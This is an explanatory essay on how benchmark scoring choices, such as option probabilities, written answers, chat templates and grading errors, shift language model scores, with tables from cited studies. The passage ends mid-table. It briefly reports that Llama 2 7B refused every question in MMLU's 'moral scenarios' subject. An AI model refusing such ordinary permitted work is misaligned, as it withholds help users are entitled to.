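# Do benchmark scores understate what chat language models can do?

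## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. To test a language model, researchers give it the questions, mark its replies and publish the share that were correct. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and safety teams use them to judge whether a model has dangerous skills.

The wording of the prompt, the required form of the reply, the answer key and the software that searches each reply for an answer all affect a model's benchmark score. A fault in any of these can lower or raise the score, and large faults turn up even in prominent tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked questions from six physics benchmarks. Most of the apparent model failures they examined came from faulty questions, answer keys or grading. On the physics part of Humanity's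 Last Exam, a set of hard questions by subject experts, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections. The first score covers 202 questions and the second covers 116, so the rise reflects both fairer marking and the removal of bad questions.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the prompt, it computes a raw score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

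p(token *i*) = exp(*z_i*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*)

In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 as the next token. To produce text, the software picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs. An evaluator can therefore look for an answer either in the probabilities at a single position or in the generated text.

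The logit margin is the difference between the logits of two candidate answer tokens, such as YES and NO. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a margin of 2 in favour of YES makes YES about 7.4 times as probable as NO. The margin ignores every other token, so it can strongly favour YES even when the model would almost certainly begin its reply with some other word.

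A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, as in an exam paper. A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and reply in conversation, using many examples of instructions with suitable responses. Its training text also contains a chat template, the special markers that separate user and assistant messages. When a user asks a chat model for the capital of France, the model typically receives a marker and some general instructions from the developer, then a marker that opens the user's turn, then the question. A benchmark can therefore present the same question with or without the template. The *chat templates* page of the documentation for the lm-evaluation-harness software shows a question about the colour of the sky in both forms. In the template version, a marker that opens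 the assistant's turn comes between "Answer:" and the place where the answer goes.

### One question, from prompt to mark

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice material for real exams. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%. The test no longer separates the best models. Frontier models now routinely exceed 90%, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6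 and Claude Opus 5 among the models without an MMLU score. MMLU is still a useful example because its format is simple. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is so hard to grade.

One of the mathematics questions reads: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The correct answer is B, since 100 − 25 + 1 = 76. Anyone who forgets to add the 1 gets 75, which is option A.

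The harness is the software that sends benchmark questions to a model and computes the score. It first builds a prompt. In the original MMLU procedure, the prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples and the new question, and ends with "Answer:". Under option-probability scoring, the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as the model's answer, so the model never writes a reply. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way. Under written-answer scoring, the model writes a reply, and the harness finds the answer in it by pattern matching or with the help of another model, a step called answer extraction. With either method, the harness scores each answer 1 or 0 against the key and averages over all questions.

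An invented example shows how much these choices can affect a score. Suppose a chat model gives "The" a probability of 0.70 as its first token, "A" 0.05 and "B" 0.04. Option-probability scoring picks A and records a wrong answer. When allowed to write a full response, the same model correctly answers, "The list runs from 25 to 100 inclusive, so it has 76 numbers." A harness that searches only for an option letter still records 0, while one that can match 76 to option B records 1.

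A benchmark can also give a model credit for an answer it would not have written. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a question on which a model ranks the correct letter highest among the four options, but its most probable token overall is "Zygote", which is not one of the options. The model gets the mark if the benchmark compares the probabilities of the options, but not if it grades the generated text. The company offers this more as an illustration than as a real case, though it did find that the order of models on its public leaderboard changed with the version of MMLU used.

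| Stage | How a correct answer can lose the mark | How a wrong answer can gain it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and key | The key names the wrong option, or the question has no single answer | The model picks the same wrong option as the key |
| Prompt | Unfamiliar wording or a missing chat template disrupts the reply | The training data already contained the question and its answer |
| Reply | A length limit cuts off the working before the answer appears | The model lands on the right letter by chance |
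| Extraction | The software finds no letter in a reply that gives the number | The software picks up a letter that the reply mentions and then rejects |
| Comparison | The grader treats an equivalent expression as a different one | The grader accepts a vague reply as a match |

Guessing can account for much of a score. If a model has the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that crude assumption, GPT-3's score of 43.9% means it had the answer to about 25% of the questions. Errors in the answer key also affect scores. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates, from a sample of questions that annotators checked by hand, that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error.

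### Three claims about a low score

The claim that benchmark scores understate ability can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: the grader misread the reply, another prompt or format would have produced a better reply, or the model encodes the answer internally without writing it.

A claim of misreading concerns only the marking, so an evaluator can test it by having qualified people re-mark the same replies, preferably without seeing the original marks and with a sample of the replies that earned credit included. Ansari and colleagues found an example in a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) and the key had (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the automatic grader compared how the expressions looked and gave no credit. Across the three benchmarks that drew on public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent failures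 to the grader or the benchmark and four to the model. On four of the six benchmarks, however, they examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so that part of the audit could not find wrong answers that had been marked right.

Their results on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, come closest to isolating the effect of grading. Before the auditors changed any questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 problems under the new grading, compared with a published score of 32.3% on 70 problems. Most of that gap therefore comes from the evaluation rather than the wording of the questions. The comparison is still loose, because the physicists had no access to the official solutions and graded against their own.

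Testing whether a better prompt would raise the score requires a new run, because the original reply may have been wrong and fairly marked. The evaluator gives the same model the same questions with changed instructions, and marks the replies just as strictly. The new prompt must not hint at the answers. The evaluator should also choose it using separate questions, since anyone who tries fifty prompts on the test will probably find one that does well by luck. Such a run measures elicited performance, which is what a model does under one stated prompt, decoding method (the rule for picking tokens) and scoring rule. The format tax compares runs that differ only in the required output format. It is accuracy with a free-form reply minus accuracy when the test requires a set format.

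Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a study in which people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses. The researchers graded the answers correctly, but they gave the people instructions, training and feedback, and gave the models only the task. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

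Better replies cannot show that a model already had the answer, because a longer prompt or room for written working may have let it construct one. Evidence that a model has an answer it doesn't give has to come from inside the model, such as from a logit margin or a probe. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's internal activations. An evaluator who uses a probe must rule out that the probe worked out the answer by itself. It also helps to alter the model's internal state and check whether the reply changes with it.

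### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long worked with a similar gap in people between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb. By contrast, an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the necessary knowledge.

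Psychologists tell these cases apart by removing the suspected obstacle. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea of gravity, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them objects that floated without support, a test that needs no hand control, the infants stared longer, which suggests surprise. The same method can confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead, and Nim never acquired its grammar. Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to meet the same standard, and reports examples of both outcomes. Some image classifiers give bizarre labels to patterns of noise, but they must choose from a fixed list. People under the same constraint agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. Nine image-recognition networks, however, stayed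 at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and no such constraint seemed to explain the failure.

Applied to language models, the word "knows" invites a quarrel about whether a machine can know anything. Millière and Rathkopf avoid it by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They warn against treating every failure as proof that the capacity is absent, and describe three kinds of obstacle that can produce a failure without such a lack:

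- The task may demand something extra. A test of grammar may require the model to answer a question about grammar.
- The model may have too little computation available. Many problems need several steps, and a model that must answer at once has no room for them.
- One internal process may interfere with another. Small networks that had already formed a general method for a type of addition still failed test items, because memorised answers got in the way.

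A failure shows that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capacity (*Deflating Deflationism*, 2025).

The extra demand that a question places on a language model can be measured. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing six models. The direct method gives a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The prompting method quotes the same words and asks the model which word is most likely to come next. The direct method nearly always gave better results, and the two methods agreed less as the prompts and tasks moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks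 linguistic knowledge. They suggest that a model's competence, if it has any, is most naturally found in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, and that its replies to prompts are performance.

Hu and Levy's work does little to defend option-probability scoring. In one of their experiments, the prompted version shows two numbered sentences, asks which is better English and compares the probabilities of "1" and "2". MMLU's original scoring does the same with four letters, so on their account it measures performance. Their evidence is also limited to knowledge of language and to prompts without solved examples, and they left out chat models because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites newer evidence of the same kind, from a base model that could not reply in the format of a test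 about other people's false beliefs but showed the relevant competence in the probabilities it gave to alternative endings.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. In a 2023 passage that Hu and Levy quote, Katzir writes that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". As Hu and Levy understand the argument, a model's weights and the preceding text completely determine its next-word probabilities, and the model computes them in full every time. A person who misreads a tangled sentence can recover with more time, but Katzir holds that a model gains nothing from more time or resources.

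The last part of this is now out of date. Models that write out their working before they answer do better on hard mathematics and science problems when they are allowed to write more of it. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to buy larger jars because the "____ were too big". With the same weights and the same sentence, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of computation and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds.

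Part of Katzir's objection still holds. If any failure can be put down to some obstacle, no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability, and talk of hidden competence becomes empty. In an early example from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-3 could complete a description of the order of operations in arithmetic but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. One could say that the model had the competence and failed to show it, but it is at least as natural to say that it could recite the rule and could not apply it. Latent competence is a usable idea only if it means what a model could do under a stated method of access that does not itself supply the answers. Others can then try the method and may find that it fails.

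### Which error does the harm

The harm a wrong score can do depends on the decision based on it. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the model scores low only because the harness cannot read its replies. The laboratory may then release the model with too few safeguards, and users, who read the replies directly, will find the ability. An understated score is therefore the more dangerous error when testing for hazardous abilities. For a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model for advice, an overstated score is more dangerous because it exposes patients to a system that fails more often than anyone expects. An understated score might lead the hospital to reject a useful tool.

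These two evaluators should want different numbers even from the same test. After the corrections by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7% over four attempts at each physics question from Humanity's Last Exam, and it solved 91.4% of the questions at least once. The higher figure is better for assessing hazards, since an attacker who can check results can fail three times and still succeed. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, even the average may overstate how dependable it is. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests with matched pairs of questions about chains of objects in front of or behind one another. On the longest chains, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had a mean accuracy of 73.1% but answered both questions in a pair correctly only 56.8% of the time. The lower figure is the better guide for a user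 who needs dependable answers.

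## Scoring option probabilities or the written answer

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option, A, is that transporter proteins known as GLUT4 carry it in. The wrong options are that it enters only when insulin is present (B), by way of hexokinase (C) or through monocarboxylic acid transporters (D). A harness can grade the model's written reply to this question, or it can use option-probability scoring in one of three ways:

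- comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D
- comparing the probabilities of the full option texts
- comparing the full texts with an adjustment for their length

The probability of a full text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Harnesses add logarithms instead of multiplying, because the products become too small for a computer to handle accurately:

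log P(option) = Σ_j log p(token *j* | prompt, earlier tokens of the option)

Each further token can only lower an option's total log-probability, so choosing the option with the highest total tends to favour short options. Length normalisation divides the total by the number of tokens or characters. Suppose a model gives option A a total of −12 over eight tokens and option C a total of −8 over four. C scores higher on the totals, but A scores higher per token (−1.5 against −2.0), even though the model's probabilities are the same in both cases.

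In full-text scoring, the harness can list the options in the prompt, or it can leave them out and score each one as a continuation of the question alone. Researchers call the second method the cloze format.

### Three implementations of MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored well below the figures in Meta's paper. Hugging Face ran eight models through three programs for measuring MMLU. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford University, checked whether the model generated the correct letter. The leaderboard used an early version of lm-evaluation-harness, which compared the probabilities of full answers, each consisting of a letter and the option text.

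| Model | Original code (letter probabilities) | HELM (generated letter) | Early harness (full answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Full-answer scoring lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points, putting it behind Falcon-40B, but raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by about 7 points. When GPT-NeoX-20B had to pick a letter, it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Perhaps the weaker models could tell a likely answer from an unlikely one but could not match the answer to its letter, though Hugging Face did not test this. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole change.

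The original MMLU code scored option probabilities and HELM scored the written answer, yet their results agreed to within 2.4 points on every model. These were mostly base models, and each prompt contained five solved examples, each ending in a letter. A model that continues this pattern will usually write a letter next, and that letter will be the one with the highest probability. The maintainers of lm-evaluation-harness later changed their MMLU code to match the original.

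Hugging Face considered choosing whichever scoring rule gave the highest average score, reasoning that it brought out the most ability. But comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters excludes every other reply a model could give, which may help weak models too much.

### When the first token and the reply disagree

A chat model may open with "Sure!" or decline to answer, so its first token may not be an option letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six open chat models of the time, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and three from Mistral, on questions presented ten times each with the options in a different order. Each time, they recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in the model's written reply. The mismatch rate is the share of cases in which the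 two answers differed. The MMLU prompt contained no solved examples and told the model to give only a single letter.

| Chat model | Mismatch rate on MMLU | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
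| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

All six models did better on their written answers, but only the two smaller Llama models did much better. The accuracy figures don't show most of the disagreement between the two scoring rules. Llama 2 7B gave different answers under the two rules on about half the questions, yet its accuracy differed by only 6.1 points. Most of these disagreements didn't affect the gap, because either both answers were wrong or questions where only the first token was right offset questions where only the written answer was right.

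On 414 survey questions about public issues, which have no correct answers, the mismatch rate ranged from 66.2% for the smallest Llama model to 13.3% for the largest. Stricter instructions reduced it for five of the six models. Including a sample question in the prompt could make the mismatch worse. When the sample ended with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time under first-token scoring, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

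First-token scoring can also credit a model for answers that a user would never see. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", so its written answers scored zero there. First-token scoring still picked a letter for each question, and some of those letters were correct. Random letters would get about 224 of the subject's 895 questions right, which is 1.6% of MMLU's 14,042 test questions. Neither score is strong evidence of what the model knew, because the zero came from refusals and the correct letters may have been luck.

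*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, tested robustness by changing MMLU questions in ways that should not affect the answer, such as misspelling words, swapping words and reordering the options. It measured consistency by the entropy of a model's answers, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. With reordered options, Llama 2 7B had an entropy of 1.04 when scored by first token and 0.68 when scored by written answer. Google's Gemma 7B had 0.87 and 0.56. With misspelled words, Llama 2 7B had 0.63 and 0.40. Mistral 7B was about equally consistent under both scoring methods, as expected from its low mismatch rate.

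The researchers then added three options: "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". This changed the first-token answer on up to 70% of questions for the Llama and Gemma models, and the written answer on far fewer. A consistent answer can still be wrong, but Gemma's written answers were also much more accurate than its first-token answers, at 50.8% compared with 30.2%. They remained more accurate after a statistical correction for the model's preference for particular letters.

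Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Reading that token made Gemma's results slightly more robust, but still less robust than its written answers. *Look at the Text* also gives Llama 2 7B a written accuracy of 43.1% rather than 41.0%, so that model's gap is uncertain by a couple of percentage points.

### What the first token measures

The first token of a chat model's reply often reflects its habits of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. Yet the model's answers were almost equally accurate whichever of the top twenty tokens the researchers forced it to begin with. In the base version, the probabilities were less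 concentrated, and accuracy fell as the opening became less likely. The chat model's results show that an opening can reveal little about the answer that follows, but they don't measure the error in any multiple-choice score, because these problems have written solutions.

First-token scoring can also misread a reply that starts with a valid option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which would be scored as A. It proposes prefilling, in which the harness writes the first words of the reply and reads the probabilities after them.

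An evaluator can detect part of the problem without knowing any correct answers by adding up the probabilities of all the permitted options. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this sum the option mass in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. If it is tiny, the model is about to write something other than a permitted option. Ordinary scoring misses this because it compares the options only with one another and always selects the most probable one.

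Their main experiment used a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one set of 120 prompts, the most probable first token of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, was a letter 118 times, meaning the model was about to answer the quoted question before making the forecast. The median option mass, the total probability of the permitted replies, was about 10⁻¹⁵, but the scoring software returned a forecast every time.

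These forecasts predicted whether a reader would answer correctly no better than chance, averaging 0.493 across three Qwen3 models on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Guo and colleagues prefilled the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median option mass rose above one half on all nine models they tested, and the Qwen3 average on the ranking measure rose to 0.615. The improved forecasts were still slightly less accurate overall than giving every reader a 50% chance, so a high option mass does not guarantee a useful score.

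A score can still be useful when the option mass is low. In another test, Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether their own earlier answers were true or false. "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, but the ratio between them still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, at 0.860 on a set of trivia questions. A low option mass is a reason to check the score against the written reply, or against some other measure of what it should predict.

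Even the handling of a space can affect a model's score. The chat templates for two of the models Guo and colleagues tested left out the space that normally comes before an answer, so the most probable next token was often a space. They cite Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2025), who found that the treatment of spaces could change multiple-choice accuracy by up to 11%.

### Different wordings of the same answer

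Comparing the probabilities of full option texts means the model doesn't have to match answers to letters, but it makes the score depend on wording. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model that has not seen the options may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not listed. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may score higher. Surface form competition occurs when several wordings of one answer split its probability and the test counts only one of them.

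Their remedy divides the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". The score then measures how much the question raises the option's probability, which reduces the disadvantage of rare wordings. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% with raw probabilities, 43.8% with length normalisation and 58.0% with the new rule. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, length normalisation did best, with 77.2%, compared with 57.6% for raw probabilities and 53.5% for the new rule.

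Holtzman and colleagues checked whether competition between wordings caused the differences between the scoring rules. They reversed a test of cause and effect so that the model scored the same fixed text after each option. This removed the competition, and the differences disappeared.

The problem shrinks when the model can see the options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when surface form competition cannot change a result. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 could all belong to synonyms of "puddle" and it would still lose. In general, competition is harmless on a question if

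1 − option mass < P(top option) − P(second option)

With lettered options and one solved example in the prompt, all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested put close to 100% of their probability on the options, but this did not always improve accuracy. Two of the base models were most accurate when given only the question, which was also when they put the least probability on the options. For the strongest instruction-trained models, listing the options was crucial, and the correction proposed by Holtzman and colleagues usually lowered accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend using the correction without listing the options for base models, and listing lettered options without the correction for instruction-trained models.

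A newer remedy is to score several wordings of every option. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) first tested how much wording matters. They trained English models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, and matching Spanish models on a machine translation of the same text, so each pair saw the same facts if the translation preserved the content. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the smallest English model beat the matching Spanish one by 5.3 points when options were scored by raw probability. Normalising by tokens widened the gap to 8.0 points, and a correction like that of Holtzman and colleagues left a gap of 4.4 points. When the same two models wrote their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

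The ParaEval method uses Claude to generate about five paraphrases of each option. It scores each option by the highest probability among the original and its paraphrases, then picks the option with the highest score. It paraphrases the wrong options too, because paraphrasing only some options skews accuracy. On ARC-Easy, paraphrasing only the correct answer raised the smallest English model's accuracy by about 8%, and paraphrasing only the wrong answers cut it by about 12%.

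| Test and model size | English, standard | Spanish, standard | English, ParaEval | Spanish, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 billion | 33.5% | 30.9% | 34.4% | 33.9% |
| MMLU, 8 billion | 41.2% | 37.8% | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| ARC-Easy, 1 billion | 72.3% | 70.0% | 70.5% | 70.2% |
| HellaSwag, 1 billion | 44.4% | 43.6% | 41.3% | 41.5% |

The gap between the languages narrows to about half a point or less in each row, but some scores fall. On HellaSwag, both models lose more than two points. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that the English model had benefited from awkwardly worded wrong answers that were easy to dismiss, so standard scoring had overstated its ability on some questions.

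To separate the effect of wording from that of language, the researchers also trained an English model on text translated into Spanish and back. Its deficit on ARC-Easy fell from 2.3 points to 0.1 under ParaEval. On HellaSwag, a deficit of 4.4 points became a lead of 1.3, so the correction can overshoot. The method may also favour the right answer, because Claude first answers each question in its own words and the software adds that answer to the paraphrases only if it is correct. The evidence is strongest for models without chat training, although open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern between English and Spanish.

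### The better format depends on the task

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared lettered options with the cloze format on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The first format uses the probability the model gives to each option's letter, and the cloze format uses the probability it gives to the option's full text. Neither lets the model write a reply. Without solved examples, average accuracy on MMLU was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with full texts, while on HellaSwag it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full texts. Letters also did better on science and common-sense questions, and full texts did better on two other tests that involve completing a passage or sentence.

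This makes sense because a question like "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" is hard to answer without seeing the choices, whereas language models learn to predict how a story ends. Solved examples reduced the differences between formats, but even with ten of them, a model often still scored lower in the worse format than in the better one.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to choose a format for each question. When it was trained on each model's own results, average accuracy compared with the better single format rose by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.0 on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, but fell by 1.2 points on MMLU. When the classifier was trained on human judgements about which format suited a question, accuracy fell on most tests, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA.

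Lee and colleagues take the gains as evidence that a fixed format underestimates models, but their classifier also receives the position of the correct answer, so it could learn to choose whichever format is likely to produce that answer. Two independent random guesses on a two-option question are each right half the time, but at least one is right 75% of the time. Choosing between them with knowledge of the correct answer could therefore raise the score from 50% to 75%, even if the model were only guessing. This may explain why Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest Qwen model, rose from 52.9% to 81.2% on WinoGrande, well above the 71.3% that the much larger Qwen3 8B reached with the same method. The study's comparison of fixed formats is sounder because it doesn't have this flaw.

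### What current evaluations use

Evaluations of commercial chat models now mostly grade written answers, partly because token probabilities are often unavailable. HELM stopped using them for MMLU because many companies' interfaces, including the one for Claude 3, do not provide them, according to Mai and Liang in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, option-probability scoring works on open models that researchers run themselves but only partly on GPT-4o, because OpenAI's interface gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

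*BenchMarker* (2026), a study of flaws in multiple-choice tests, rejects first-token probabilities as brittle. It instead asks ten models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Cohere families to state their chosen option in a structured reply.

Scores for written answers still depend on how the model is prompted. Claude 3 answered HELM's questions in full sentences, despite five examples that ended in a letter, until Mai and Liang added "Answer with only a single letter." Mai and Liang's scores differed from the developers' own by up to 5.0 points. They also point out that Google reported two written-answer scores for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, 90.04% with a method that let the model write out its reasoning and 83.7% with the usual five examples.

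Option-probability scoring remains common for base models, which may not give a readable reply, and for checking models during training, because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It is also still used in software that has one model judge another. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 grader configurations in OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation package, quote a question with lettered options to the judge and take the first A or B in its reply as the verdict.

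## Testing a model through its chat interface

In published comparisons, putting benchmark questions in a model's chat template has raised some scores and lowered others, even though chat models learn to converse from text laid out in that template. When the harness switched from raw text to the template, Qwen3 32B's score rose from 37% to 88% on a programming test but fell from 40% to 1% on a set of mathematics problems. The two tests used the template in very different ways.

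### One question in three forms

Suppose a harness gives a model one solved example, "What is 1 + 1?", followed by the MMLU question on how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100. Both questions have four options. The harness can build this prompt in at least three ways.

| Form | What the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Raw text | The example with its options and "Answer: B", then the new question with its options and "Answer:" |
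| Template, example as plain text | A marker that opens the user's turn, all of the raw text above, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Template, example as an earlier turn | The example question inside a user's turn, "B" inside an assistant's turn, the new question inside a second user's turn, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn |

In raw text, the model's reply comes straight after "Answer:", and in the preceding example a letter follows that word. In the second form, the same pattern is inside the user's message. The model has to begin a new reply, and its training makes it more likely to open with a sentence or an explanation. In the third form, the conversation already contains a reply that is only a letter, which gives the model an example of the format for its own reply.

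A harness that wraps an old prompt in the chat template can produce something unlike any conversation the model trained on. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) criticise lm-evaluation-harness for doing this with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The raw prompt ends with "Answer: Let's think step by step.", which makes sense as an opening for a base model to continue. The chat version put those words at the end of the user's message. It also kept a system prompt (the general instructions before the user's first message) that did not suit a chat model.

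The most serious fault, in their view, affected reasoning models. Qwen3 normally writes its reasoning between two special markers and then gives its answer. The harness left nothing between the markers, and the reasoning came after them, where the model had not learned to put it.

Caillaut and colleagues rewrote every task so that the system prompt asks for a reply ending with the chosen letter in a set phrase, the user's message contains only the question and its options, and the reasoning goes between the markers. They usually saw little difference between raw text and chat format, except on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Qwen3 32B scored 37% there with raw text and 88% in chat format, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 66% and 78%. They don't say what went wrong with the raw prompts. They also changed the wording when they added the chat template, so the template alone may not explain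 the gain.

Some evaluators leave out the chat template so that chat models get the same input as base models, which have no use for it. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, did this with eight Qwen2.5 models, checking whether each model gave the better or the worse of two responses to a prompt a higher probability per token. The chat version scored higher than the base version at all four sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the chat version favoured the better response in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for the base version. Chat training can therefore show up in a score without the template, at least when the model only has to rate text written by others.

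### When the template lowered accuracy

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, studied what happens when a model skips or repeats some of its layers. To choose a prompt for that work, they tested six open chat models with and without the chat template on 200 school and competition mathematics problems. All six scored lower with the template. The prompt began with an instruction to give only the final answer, inside a box written in mathematical typesetting code, followed by the solved example "What is 1+1?", the instruction again and the new problem. With the template, all of this went into a single user message, and some models also received a system prompt.

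The harness let each model write up to 50 tokens and checked for the right answer in a box, rather than scoring by option probabilities. Fifty tokens is only a sentence or two of working, so a model that starts to explain itself can hit the limit before it writes the box and score zero even if its method was correct.

Westerhoff and colleagues also ran a larger test on 10,000 problems. One of the prompts used the template but gave the solved example as an earlier turn. The table shows both tests.

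| Model | Raw text (200 problems) | Template, example in the user's message (200) | Raw text (10,000 problems) | Template, example as an earlier turn (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 MoE | 22.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 34.8% | 51.4% |
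| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 18.8% |

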